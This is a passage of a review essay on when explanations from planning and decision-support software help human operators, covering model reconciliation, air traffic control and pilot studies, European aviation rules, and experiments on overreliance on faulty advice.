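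How much shorter this makes an explanation depends on the problem. Chakraborti and colleagues randomly removed parts of the model in three standard planning problems to imitate an operator's ignorance. In a block-stacking problem with ten differences, a minimal complete explanation needed two or three corrections, while a monotonic one needed three to five. In a delivery problem with five differences, both kinds needed four or five corrections, so they were barely shorter than a list of every difference, if at all.

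The search can also be slow. Ten differences allow 1,024 combinations of corrections, and the software has to solve a planning problem for each one it tries. In one block-stacking task, the search took 18 seconds with three differences and nearly two hours with ten. Faster computers help, but *On the Computational Complexity of Model Reconciliations* proves that the problem is Σ₂ᴾ-complete. Theorists generally believe such problems are harder in the worst case than NP-complete ones. Chakraborti and colleagues tried a shortcut that replaces the full check with quicker tests. It usually found explanations of the same size, but in two delivery problems it stopped at three corrections when a complete explanation needed five.

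Several explanations may also be equally short, but people may not find them equally good. *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2021) reports that people in an earlier study preferred corrections about what an action does. Counting corrections would not identify the ones people prefer.

### Tests with people

Chakraborti's team then tested the method with students and a simulated search-and-rescue robot (*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation – An Empirical Study*). The robot is inside a damaged building, where rubble has blocked some passages and collapsed walls have opened others. Its commander is outside and has only the old map.

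In the first experiment, 22 people played the robot and explained their route to the commander by marking changes on the commander's map. Twelve could mark as many changes as they liked, and they mostly marked every difference. The other ten had instructions to use as little information as possible, and they mostly produced minimal complete explanations. The researchers had expected both groups to leave out irrelevant details, but the maps had few differences and there was no time limit, so marking everything took little effort. The researchers had also told participants to annotate the map, so the result doesn't show that participants would have chosen this kind of explanation on their own.

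In the second experiment, 27 people played the commander. They decided for each of 12 maps whether the robot's route was the best or merely one that would work, and they could give up a few points to get an explanation. People who asked for one usually judged the route correctly. They also noticed when an explanation showed that the route would work but not whether a better one existed. Most agreed that the explanations were helpful and easy to understand.

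This is good evidence that people can follow such corrections on a map, but weaker evidence that the corrections would help an operator catch a bad plan. After an explanation, the right answer was usually that the route was the best, so a player who simply trusted the robot would also have scored well. No route was impossible, and the players had no other tasks.

The order of corrections may also matter. In the three-route example, an operator who hears "A is blocked", "B costs 10" and "C costs 12" in that order will favour B, then C, then B again. If they hear about C first, then A, then B, they change their mind only once. Zakershahrak, Marpally and colleagues (2020), in *Order Matters*, trained software to order corrections the way people had in a simulated emergency. The order it learned tended to avoid repeated large changes of plan.

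New participants then had four minutes to find a safe way out of a damaged nuclear plant after hearing which places were dangerous. With the learned order, 26 of 27 chose the correct route, compared with 41 of 48 who heard the facts in random order and 8 of 12 who heard them in order of distance. Workload ratings were also lowest with the learned order. But the difference between the learned and random orders could easily be chance. The researchers had also excluded 76 of the 163 people they recruited, partly for taking too long, which would have hidden some of the harm of any order that slowed people down.

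### Doing what the operator expects

A robot can avoid some explanations by choosing a plan that already makes sense to the operator, even if it costs more. Researchers call this explicable planning. Suppose the operator in the route example knows that A is blocked and B costs 10, but still thinks C costs 9. The robot could explain that C costs 12 and take B, or take C without explaining, at an extra cost of 2. Agreeing on a plan in advance also reduces the number of messages, but by changing the operator's expectations instead of the robot's route.

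An earlier version of the search-and-rescue study (2018) gives average costs for three kinds of plan:

| Kind of plan | Average cost to the robot | Average number of corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the robot | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Compromise | 8.5 | 1 |
| What the operator expects | 16 | None |

The averages come from partly different maps, so the exact ratios mean little. They still show that a robot may have to take a much less efficient route to avoid giving a short explanation. Sometimes it can't avoid explaining, because the expected route is blocked.

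People in the experiment asked for fewer explanations when the route matched their map, but still requested one about a third of the time. The researchers attributed this partly to the game, which encouraged caution, and partly to the difficulty of working out the best route even on one's own map. To predict such reactions, a robot would need to know which plans make sense to people, not only which are best on their map. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes one approach, in which people label plans and software learns to predict their labels from how far each plan departs from the one they expected.

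Expected behaviour also leaves the operator unaware that their map is wrong. If they later have to send a person into the building, or the robot loses contact and chooses its own route, they will still be relying on that map. Expected behaviour is therefore most suitable when it takes little extra time or effort and the operator's mistake will not matter later.

### Why this and not that?

Operators often have a particular alternative in mind, which researchers call the foil. A contrastive explanation says why the robot chose its plan over the foil. Model reconciliation normally has to show that the robot's plan beats every alternative. But if the operator asks why the robot chose B and not A, the explanation only has to show that B beats A, which may take fewer corrections to the operator's model.

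*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) treats an operator's question about an alternative as a new constraint on the plan. If the operator asks why the robot did not take C, the software can plan again with C as a requirement and report that the trip would cost 12 instead of 10. This method does not require guessing what the operator believes, but it works only if the operator asks.

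Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, tested whether people benefit from contrastive answers. A BDI (belief, desire, intention) agent is a program that chooses actions using its stored beliefs, goals and plans. In Winikoff's example, an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. A full answer to "Why did you get your own card?" contains six reasons, including that a colleague with a coffee machine is out and that the agent prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee. The answer to the contrastive question "Why your own card and not a colleague's?" needs only two reasons, that the agent's own card was available and that it prefers to use that one.

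In simulations with 1,000 randomly generated agents, contrastive explanations stayed about the same length while full ones grew. Winikoff then showed people six situations involving a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. One group read full explanations, another read contrastive ones and a third read none. The analysis covered the 104 people who passed attention checks and gave consistent answers about trust.

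People trusted both systems more with contrastive explanations (median ratings of 3.5 and 3.67 out of 5) than with full ones (around 3). But neither kind produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two situations, people who had read full explanations were significantly less confident that the system had done the right thing than people given no explanation.

Winikoff regards both systems as trustworthy, so this loss of confidence was undesirable. Full explanations may have been too long or complex. They may also have given people reasons to disagree with, which would be useful if a system were wrong. The experiment can't settle this, because it included no bad decisions for people to catch, and it measured how well people felt they understood the systems, not how well they could predict them.

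When people compared the two kinds of explanation, they preferred the contrastive one in two situations and the full one in two others, with no clear preference in the rest. This may be partly because the contrastive explanation sometimes used a badly chosen alternative. In one situation, the robot explained why it had turned a pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it, but didn't mention that the pancake was ready to turn. That doesn't help much if someone wanted to know why the robot had turned the pancake at all. Winikoff suggests letting users name the alternative themselves.

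### What does the operator believe?

The main difficulty for model reconciliation is that the machine needs an accurate model of what the operator believes. The 2017 paper assumed that this model was available. That is reasonable for a rescue team that starts with the same building plan, but less so once people have talked on the radio or received reports from elsewhere.

Sreedharan and colleagues offer two ways to handle uncertainty about the operator's beliefs. The first is to find one explanation that works for every model the operator might have. Suppose the robot estimates a 30% chance that the operator has already heard that B costs 10. "A is blocked" then has a 70% chance of working, whereas "A is blocked and C costs 12" works either way. The second is to ask the operator a question, such as what they think B costs, and then give a shorter explanation. The first can make explanations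 longer, and the second takes up the operator's time.

The robot can also learn from objections. *On Model Reconciliation* (2022) describes an exchange in which the robot proposes a plan with some corrections, and the person replies that a correction doesn't fit, that a step won't work or that they know a shorter plan. This continues until the person has no more objections. The method assumes that the person will notice every problem.

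A newer approach uses the operator's question as evidence of what they believe. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a version built for a robotic arm on a wheelchair. If the user asks why the arm can't pick up the greenish cup, a language model works out which object they mean, then searches the robot's records to check whether the robot knows that kind of object, whether it has detected one nearby, and whether it must do something else first. The system gives the first mismatch it finds as the explanation.

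In a test on 40 recorded situations, the system correctly explained every case of an undetected object and 79% of cases where the robot believed that a condition for the action was not met. Some mistakes occurred because the robot's records listed a kitchen cabinet under its IKEA product name. Adding a glossary of such names raised the 79% to 92%. The researchers have not yet tested whether users find the explanations helpful.

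Users of this system can also correct the robot when its model is the wrong one, for example by saying that the microwave is open when the robot believes it is closed. But the software may overwrite its record with the correction, so a mistaken user could replace a true belief with a false one. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) calls for similar caution when a machine models what a person believes. Language models can help propose those beliefs, but something still has to check the proposals.

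An operator who wrongly thinks they agree with the machine has no reason to ask a question or object. In the search-and-rescue game, players did not ask for an explanation in about 40% of the cases where their own map contained a better route than the robot's. Players lost 5 points for each explanation they requested, and a right answer scored 70 points more than a wrong one, so asking was worthwhile if it raised the chance of a right answer by more than about seven percentage points. Some players may have been confident enough in their answer to keep the 5 points, but the researchers think many had probably not noticed the better route.

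A machine that knew these players' maps could have offered the explanation without waiting for a question. But even with perfect knowledge of the operator's beliefs, the basic method gives no explanation when the operator has the wrong reasons for thinking the plan is best. An operator who knows that A is blocked but wrongly thinks B costs 7 will agree with the robot's choice of B, so the software won't correct the mistake.

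Asking the 737 crew whether they agreed with the programmed route might not have revealed their mistake either. It would have been better to ask what cruising altitude they thought the computer had stored. Similarly, asking the robot's operator how long the trip will take would reveal a mistake that asking which route they prefer would miss. Nobody could ask about every setting, so a designer would have to choose to check the few beliefs that would do the most harm if wrong.

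## Do expert operators want explanations?

Air traffic controllers often say they don't want explanations, and an explanation is of little use to an operator who doesn't want it. Controllers are a good group to ask because they already understand the traffic in front of them, and because several European research projects have shown them automated advice with and without explanations.

Most of this advice concerns conflicts, in which two aircraft are on course to pass too close to each other. The software predicts the conflict and proposes a solution, such as turning one aircraft 15 degrees to the right. The controller can see both aircraft on the radar screen and could usually find a solution without help.

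### Advice in the controller's own style

An expert who gets unwelcome advice may want the reasons for it, or may just want different advice. The MAHALO project varied both the explanations and the advice. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues describe the project's simulations with 34 air traffic controllers in Italy and Sweden. They analysed data from 32, who averaged 21 years' experience in the Italian group and 16.5 in the Swedish one.

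Each controller first resolved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, they supervised an automated agent that handled the routine traffic and proposed a turn for each conflict. The proposal matched the controller's own habits, matched the group's habits, or came from software that searched for the best solution regardless of anyone's habits. The display showed the proposed heading as a line, either alone, with a diagram of the safe speeds and headings, or with both the diagram and a text explanation giving the software's target distance between the aircraft.

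How well the advice matched a controller's style affected whether the controller accepted it and how far they agreed with it. The display had no overall effect, but its effect varied with the kind of advice.

Separation distance mattered most for the advice that ignored controllers' habits. Controllers responded better to that advice when it aimed for a distance close to the one they preferred. Disagreements about distance are hard to resolve by explaining. Model reconciliation corrects an operator's false beliefs, but a controller who prefers a larger distance than the software aims for may not have any.

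An earlier project, MUFASA, gave 16 controllers disguised replays of their own solutions as advice. They accepted these more often than other advice, and responded faster. But they sometimes rejected their own solutions, believing a machine had produced them. In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn considered whether controllers were inconsistent in how they solved conflicts, biased against the source, or affected by how the interface presented the advice. If a controller would choose differently on another day, even a perfect explanation of why the software chose a particular turn might not persuade them.

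MAHALO's result applies to fairly simple decisions. The main experiment presented two conflicts nine times each, both involving only two aircraft, so a controller with 20 years' experience probably had little to learn from the text. None of the three sources of advice was designed to be wrong, so the experiment did not test whether the explanation would have helped controllers catch a mistake.

Controllers did want to check the advice. *Finding automation's place within air traffic control systems*, from the EU's research information service CORDIS, reports that they were open to using the system but less keen to act on its output without inspecting it. A controller can check a proposed turn by seeing how far apart the aircraft will pass, without knowing how the software chose the turn.

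### Information that controllers could not use

The ARTIMATION project compared three displays for resolving conflicts, with 10 experienced controllers and 11 students. The "black box" showed only the proposed solution. The heat map added green and red areas to mark the good and bad solutions the software had explored. The storyboard gave a timeline of changes to the aircraft's paths, a less efficient alternative, and what to do if the controller acted late.

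Many controllers preferred the black-box system. Fennedy and colleagues note that another team found the same preference, and suspect that explanations often contain the wrong information for the job.

Results from ARTIMATION's other task support this suspicion. The software predicted take-off delays, and charts made by three different methods showed which factors had lengthened or shortened each predicted delay. Controllers found one method more usable than the others, but criticised all three because the factors lacked operational relevance. A chart can accurately show which inputs changed a prediction and still not help controllers decide what to do.

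### The day before and ten minutes before

The TAPAS project studied when and how to explain automation in two air traffic management jobs with very different deadlines. Valle, Lema and colleagues, in *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain*, first tested software for staff who plan traffic a day ahead. The software finds sectors of airspace that will have too many aircraft, then delays flights on the ground to spread out the traffic. For any flight, the planner could open a decision tree showing the considerations for and against a further delay at each step of the calculation.

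These planners had far more time than a controller with two converging aircraft, but they still said the tool gave too much detail. They would not consult the step-by-step reasoning during normal work, though they thought it would probably be useful in training and certification. They wanted to know how a plan would affect each sector, and asked for totals such as the delay saved.

When the software had more authority, the planners thought they would need few explanations, because they would come to trust it by seeing it work. They already relied on an algorithm called CASA, which allocates delays without showing how it calculates them. But they wanted a guarantee that the new software would not favour particular airlines or countries. Explaining one flight's delay could not provide that guarantee, since a bias might show only across thousands of flights.

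For conflicts, where the software looked ten minutes ahead, Valle and colleagues left out explanations of how the algorithm reached its decision. The display listed the aircraft involved, when they would be closest, how severe the conflict was, and possible instructions ranked by how likely they were to solve it. Controllers could hide columns they didn't need. The tool started on a second screen, and the controllers found it very useful when the team moved it onto the radar display, because they didn't want to look away from the traffic.

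Other designers also reserve detailed reasoning for quieter periods. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* describes a 2026 system that lets controllers and instructors replay an AI agent's decisions step by step. Its designers intend the replays for training and validation, and think they would burden controllers unnecessarily in routine work.

Venditti, Minaskan and colleagues (2025), in *Construal Level Theory (CLT) for Designing Operational Explainability for Human-AI Teaming Interfaces*, set a reading time for each layer of explanation. Their assistant proposes the order in which aircraft should use the runway at Alicante airport in Spain:

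| Layer | When it is available | Intended reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Overview of expected arrivals and departures | Before or during the shift | Under 5 seconds |
| New order and main reason for a change | During the shift | Under 10 seconds |
| Data and steps behind the change | During the shift, on request | Under 1 minute |
| Log of all changes | After the shift | 1 to 5 minutes |

Controllers considered some layers unnecessary in early sessions, and the team removed them. To explain an aircraft's place in the order, the team chose the simplest explanation it had considered, the time at which the aircraft should use the runway. The reading times are design targets, and the paper does not test whether the layers improve controllers' decisions.

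### What controllers say they would use explanations for

Fennedy and colleagues began with the controllers' purposes instead of a finished display. They interviewed eight licensed controllers from four countries, three of whom were also instructors. Each imagined working at peak traffic when an AI proposed turning one aircraft and changing another's altitude, then considered eleven reasons for wanting an explanation. The answers varied widely with the reason:

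| Situation | Controllers who wanted an explanation |
|---|---|
| Writing a report | 8 of 8 |
| Justifying the action to a supervisor | 7 of 8 |
| Learning from the AI | 6 of 8 |
| Getting different advice for two similar conflicts | 6 of 8 |
| Disagreeing with the advice | 4 of 8 |
| Doubting a new system | 1 of 8, plus 2 on request |
| Agreeing with the advice | 0 of 8, plus 1 on request |

The controllers most often wanted explanations for the tasks they considered least important. On average, they ranked ensuring safety highest among the eleven goals, and reports and communication with supervisors lowest. With only eight controllers, the differences in ranking were not statistically significant, but their comments were consistent with the ranking. Some saw paperwork as a matter for managers and hoped AI would save them time on it.

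Two controllers also thought AI could write a report in a way that protected them, which would help the controller but not necessarily an investigator.

Controllers were divided on whether an explanation is useful when they disagree with the system's advice. One said they mostly wouldn't need an explanation after rejecting the advice, since they had finished with the problem. Another accepted that they might have missed something and said an explanation could completely change their decision. Controllers who wanted help during live work suggested a "Why?" button or a few keywords, with fuller explanations available when replaying the radar recording.

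All eight controllers did say that explanations had been very important when they were learning the job, so they don't object to explanations in general. But the interviews were about an imaginary system, and eight people are too few to establish what controllers in general want. People who have never used such a tool may also misjudge what would help them at a busy moment.

### Airline pilots and a diversion planner

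Airline pilots in a NASA experiment reacted more favourably. In *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, Sadler, Battiste and colleagues asked 12 pilots to act as ground operators and find alternative airports for six aircraft under time pressure. All but one of the pilots had flown more than 10,000 hours.

Software recommended an airport and runway for each aircraft. One version gave only the recommendation and basic facts about the runway and approach. Another added the chance of landing on the first attempt, for example 55%. The fullest version also gave reasons, such as conditions on the way there or during the landing.

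Pilots' trust was lowest when they saw only the recommendation and highest when they also saw the reasons. They checked the weather reports or approach charts behind 62–65% of the bare recommendations, but only 28–44% of those that came with more information. Whether they looked for another airport depended on the risk. The recommended landing had at least an 80% chance of success for low-risk aircraft, while even the best option had only a 40–65% chance for high-risk aircraft.

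| Aircraft | Recommendation only | With chance of success | With chance and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk: pilots explored alternatives | 74% | 38% | 37% |
| High risk: pilots explored alternatives | 73% | 76% | 78% |

Pilots followed most recommendations with every version, and the differences between versions were not significant (p > .10). These results don't support the claim in the paper's summary that agreement with the software also rose with transparency.

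The written reasons also seem to have had little effect on checking. Pilots checked and explored about as often when they saw only the chance of success as when they also saw the reasons. They could apparently tell from that single number which aircraft needed attention. In interviews, many asked for fewer menus and for weather and charts to appear automatically, which would have made the recommendation easier to check. One pilot suggested a decision method that was effectively the one the software already used, so the explanation had evidently not made that method clear to them.

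The different tasks may explain why the pilots were more receptive than the controllers. The pilots were doing a job that doesn't exist yet, and much of the relevant information was hidden behind menus. They could not easily have estimated the chance of success themselves, whereas a controller can see a two-aircraft conflict on the radar screen.

Less checking may not have been an improvement. The software's recommendation was always the best available by its own calculations, so pilots who skipped the checks saved time without missing a better airport. Skipping them could be dangerous if the recommendation were faulty.

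### What experts prefer and what helps them

These studies provide much more evidence about what experts accept, trust and like than about whether explanations help them make better decisions. The experiments with ship navigators and nuclear crews, which measured more than opinions, suggest that extra information can help experienced professionals but can also slow or distract them.

*The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (2021), by Rohan Paleja and colleagues, compared novices and experts working with a robot partner in the video game Minecraft. Explanations of the partner's behaviour helped novices but made experts perform worse. A plausible reason is that reading the explanations distracted both groups, but experts learned less from them that they could use. The experts were skilled at a game rather than licensed as controllers, so this is only indirect evidence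 about professionals.

If that reason is right, an explanation should help an expert mainly when it contains something they could not easily have worked out. Disagreement with the software can be a sign of this, depending on what the disagreement is about. If the software has taken account of an aircraft that the controller overlooked, one sentence of explanation could change the decision. But an explanation may only confirm that the controller dislikes the advice if the software simply uses a smaller gap than the controller would.

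Experts can also face unfamiliar situations. One of Fennedy's controllers described an aircraft that has to climb through the paths of three others approaching from different directions, and wanted to understand how an AI would choose the headings. Even then, the explanation must concern something the controller can act on, and the controller needs time to use it. If they must give an instruction immediately, it would be better to show the resulting separation first and the reasoning afterwards.

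Experienced controllers rarely want reasons for advice they agree with, but they may agree because they have made the same mistake as the software. A design based only on their preferences would then omit an explanation that might have revealed the mistake. Not every recommendation needs an explanation, though, because reading unnecessary ones takes time. To find out which explanations are worth the interruption, researchers would have to test experienced controllers with faulty advice as well as ask them what they prefer.

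### What European regulators ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets out non-binding objectives for explanations in Issue 2 of its *Concept Paper: guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, published in March 2024. The objectives cover AI that helps people make decisions and AI that acts under human supervision. EASA first asks developers to work out which outputs need explaining.

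Under EASA's test, the content of an explanation should let the user judge whether the decision is appropriate. The explanation might include the system's goal, its usual way of reasoning, the circumstances it took into account, any trade-off between cost and risk, and the source of its data. This test would rule out many of the details that controllers found irrelevant.

The amount of detail in an explanation should depend on the task, the situation, and the user's expertise and trust in the system. EASA expects experienced users to need less detail and people who distrust the system to want more. The interviews only partly support this. Five of the eight controllers said they would not need an explanation when they doubted a new system, and one said distrust would make them sceptical of the explanation too.

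Developers should also decide when each explanation will be available, and let users ask for more. EASA counts knowledge gained in training as "latent explainability", an idea similar to Miller's proposal to move explanation out of busy periods. EASA recommends informing people before an action that affects how the operation proceeds, such as lowering the landing gear, or one that might startle them.

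EASA's advice on urgent situations is less clear. In one passage it recommends concise explanations, but in another it sees no need for, or benefit in, explaining in real time. Developers have to decide when a situation is too urgent for even a short explanation. Users should always learn about unsafe operating conditions early enough to respond.

EASA (2026) has since proposed Issue 3, which adds more autonomous systems whose operators may be remote or absent. The agency published the proposal on 3 June and took comments until 12 August. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal blog post about the proposal's opening chapters, reports that Issue 3 still separates explanations for operators from the technical detail that engineers and investigators need. The post also describes a form of remote oversight in which a person steps in only after an alert. That person may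 not have been paying attention to the system, so the alert would have to make clear what had happened and what they could still do.

The EU's AI Act has broader requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output and use it appropriately, and to come with instructions that describe their capabilities and limits. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its relevant limits, interpret its output, watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much, and override or stop it. Neither article specifies when an operator should receive an explanation of a particular decision.

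These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, including some in employment and critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws.

Under Article 108 of the Act, EU lawmakers must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when they write aviation rules, so Articles 13 and 14 do not apply directly to certified aviation equipment on either date. EASA proposed detailed specifications for this purpose in NPA 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026). The new rules could make a particular difference in air traffic control. Large aircraft already have to meet human-factors requirements for cockpit design, but according to EASA's concept paper, the EU's common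 requirements for air traffic services contain no equivalent for equipment.

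## When do explanations lead operators to accept wrong advice?

In experiments where people choose between uncrewed vehicles, explanations have mostly made participants better at accepting good advice. They have usually not made participants better at rejecting bad advice, and in one case made them worse at it, even though a faulty reason should make a faulty recommendation easier to spot.

An overall accuracy score can hide how often operators accept wrong advice. When an aid is usually right, operators get many more chances to accept good advice than to reject bad advice, so their accuracy can rise even if they accept just as much bad advice.

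### Two kinds of mistake

The hit rate is the share of right advice that operators accept. The correct rejection rate is the share of wrong advice that they reject. The false alarm rate is the share of wrong advice that they accept, and it measures overreliance.

Let H be the hit rate and F the false alarm rate, which is 1 minus the correct rejection rate. The function z turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Signal detection theory, which deals with telling a real signal from noise, combines H and F in two ways:

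- Sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- Bias: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Sensitivity measures how well the operator tells right advice from wrong. It is zero if they accept both equally often. Bias measures whether they tend to accept or reject advice, and a negative value means they tend to accept it.

Suppose an aid recommends a plan in each of 100 missions and is right 75 times. The same operator works first without explanations and then with them:

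| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right plans accepted (of 75) | 60 | 66 |
| Wrong plans rejected (of 25) | 15 | 15 |
| Wrong plans accepted | 10 | 10 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 75 | 81 |
| Sensitivity d′ | 1.09 | 1.43 |
| Bias c | −0.29 | −0.46 |

In the first column, H is 0.80 and F is 0.40, so d′ is 0.84 + 0.25 = 1.09. The explanation raises d′ because the operator accepts more right plans and still accepts only ten wrong ones, so the operator has become better at telling them apart. If the explanation had only made the operator more willing to accept plans, d′ would have stayed at 1.09, and an operator who accepted 66 right plans would also have accepted about 13 wrong ones.

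The size of the improvement depends on how much damage each kind of mistake does. If both kinds do the same damage, the total falls by about a quarter, because there are 19 mistakes instead of 25. If accepting a wrong plan does 20 times as much damage as refusing a right one, the total falls only from 215 units to 209.

Leaning towards agreement is not a fault in itself when the aid is usually right. For this aid, the bias that does the least damage is

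c = ln[(25 × cost of accepting a wrong plan) ÷ (75 × cost of refusing a right one)] ÷ d′.

If accepting a wrong plan and rejecting a correct one are equally harmful, and d′ is 1.43, this gives a best bias of −0.77, so the operator in the example could reasonably agree even more often. If accepting a wrong plan is 20 times as harmful, the best bias is +1.33, and the operator should accept a plan only when they have a strong reason to. We therefore can't tell from bias scores whether people agree too often unless we know how harmful each kind of error is.

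### Choosing between uncrewed vehicles

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) had 131 students choose the better of two vehicles for each of 200 missions. The right choice depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle, and the importance of each changed from mission to mission. Conditions along the route, such as rain, could raise or lower a vehicle's scores. An aid recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. The students knew it made mistakes and had 25 seconds to accept its recommendation or choose the other vehicle.

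The less transparent display showed how heavily the aid weighted each factor. The more transparent one added bar charts showing each vehicle's scores, the conditions the aid had included, and how much each condition had changed a score. If the aid had left out some rain, the rain symbol was missing from the chart, and if it had miscalculated the rain's effect, the chart showed the wrong number. Students could find either error by comparing the chart with the map.

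| Measure | Less transparent | More transparent |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Sensitivity d′ | 1.81 | 2.15 |
| Bias c | −0.25 | −0.39 |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |

(The values of d′ and c are averages of each student's own scores, so they differ slightly from what the percentages would give.)

The students also rated their workload lower and their trust higher with the fuller display, but they accepted about seven wrong plans in every 100 missions with either display. A designer could easily have missed this and judged the fuller display a success on every count.

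In practice missions before the experiment, the students chose the right vehicle about 83% of the time without the aid. When the aid was wrong, they did so only 72–73% of the time, although by then they had much more experience. The comparison is rough, because the missions in which the aid was wrong may have been harder than the practice ones. Still, wrong advice may have led some students to reject an answer they would have chosen alone.

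The pattern also held when Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, pooled six experiments on similar tasks from their research group. On average, more transparency raised hit rates and sensitivity and made people more inclined to agree, but did not improve correct rejections. The gain in sensitivity was not reliable in every experiment, and neither of the two new experiments in their paper found a significant overall effect. They also note that transparency does not seem to offset the harm from time pressure, which Tatasciore and Loft had examined in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*.

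In another experiment on managing uncrewed vehicles, by Bhaskara and colleagues (2021), explanations seem to have led people to accept more wrong advice. According to Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, more transparency increased the bias towards agreeing, lowered the correct rejection rate and reduced sensitivity. In the other experiments, explanations mostly just failed to stop people accepting wrong advice.

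However, the review by van de Merwe and colleagues showed that in some experiments, transparency also helped people reject wrong advice. Hussein and colleagues found something similar with a simulated swarm of drones. *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust* reports that trust based on the swarm's reliability made people rely on it more, while trust based on transparency led to more correct rejections.

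The meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues favoured transparency overall, but its findings are also mixed. *Transparent systems, opaque results* reports that it found a large improvement in accuracy and greater dependence on the automation. Greater dependence helps operators when the automation is right but harms their decisions when it is wrong.

### When the aid is almost always right

People have less reason to check an aid that seldom fails, so its few mistakes may be the hardest to catch. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, tested this with 193 people and a similar vehicle task. The aid was reliable on either 65% or 90% of missions. Participants chose a vehicle and said whether the aid's information was accurate. A response counted as a hit only if both answers were right, so nobody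 could score well by simply agreeing.

With the less detailed display, people using the poorer aid had a lower hit rate than people using the better one. The fuller display largely removed this difference, so people could use good advice even from an aid that was often wrong.

Even with the fuller display, people still accepted some wrong advice, and they did so more often with the more reliable aid. They rejected 65% of its wrong recommendations, compared with 76% of the less reliable aid's. Gegoff and colleagues suspect that people using the more reliable aid looked less closely at the information, though they did not track where anyone looked. The evidence for this difference is fairly weak. It was significant in a planned comparison, but the broader test of whether the effect of reliability depended on the display was not significant.

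The fuller display doesn't seem to have caused the problem, because people using the better aid with the less detailed display rejected about the same share of wrong plans (67%). People with the fuller display had the information they needed to do better but apparently didn't use it.

An aid that makes fewer mistakes is still usually safer. At these rejection rates, an operator would accept about seven of 30 wrong plans from a poor aid, but only three or four of 10 from a good one. However, the operator is less likely to catch any particular mistake the good aid makes, which matters most when a single mistake could be disastrous.

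### A sign of competence, or too much trouble to check?

One account of overreliance is that people treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent, so they find its advice more persuasive without examining the reasons it gives.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) provided much of the early evidence that explanations can lead people to accept wrong advice. Previous experiments had often used an AI that was more accurate than the participants, so participants could score better by agreeing with it more often. Bansal and colleagues instead used an AI about as accurate as people on three sets of problems. People working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations brought no further improvement. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or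 wrong.

The other account is that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that many earlier experiments used explanations that took about as much work to check as the task itself. For example, when an AI answers a question about a passage and explains its answer in writing, reading the explanation can take as much effort as reading the passage. If checking saves no effort, people may as well agree, or ignore the AI and do the task themselves.

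One study used mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only its suggestion, while others also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the highlighted route went through a wall, so anyone who traced the route could see the mistake.

The highlighted route reduced overreliance in large mazes, 50 squares on each side, where searching for the exit took a lot of work and following the route took much less. It did not measurably reduce overreliance in small and medium mazes, which people could solve without too much trouble.

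The form of the explanation mattered too. Another group received the same kind of route as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right". In both medium and large mazes, these people accepted more wrong suggestions than people who saw the highlighted route, and did about as badly as people with no explanation.

The written directions also help to separate the two accounts. If an explanation worked mainly as a sign of competence, people with written directions should have accepted more wrong suggestions than people with no explanation, but they did not. However, Vasconcelos and colleagues tried to keep trust out of the experiment by not telling participants how accurate the AI was or, during the main task, which answers were right. So the experiment shows that explanations don't always act as a sign of competence, though they sometimes may.

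In the vehicle experiments in Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021), *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, participants could check the aid's advice with a calculator, at a small financial cost. With a more transparent aid, they checked less often, and their decisions were no more accurate. The experiments don't settle whether participants thought a more open aid deserved more trust or felt that the display made their own checks unnecessary. The airline pilots in NASA's diversion experiment also checked less when the software gave them more information.

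Loft and colleagues count the reduced checking as a benefit because it saved effort without making decisions less accurate. That is fair if the display shows everything the calculator would have shown, but if some errors don't appear on the display, people have given up the one check that could have found them.

A better test would give some participants an explanation that looks just as detailed but contains nothing they can check. If they accepted more wrong advice than people given no explanation, that would support the account based on competence. If only checkable explanations made a difference, that would favour the account based on effort. Both accounts could be true, for example if a confident-looking explanation makes checking seem less worthwhile.

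### What makes an explanation expose an error

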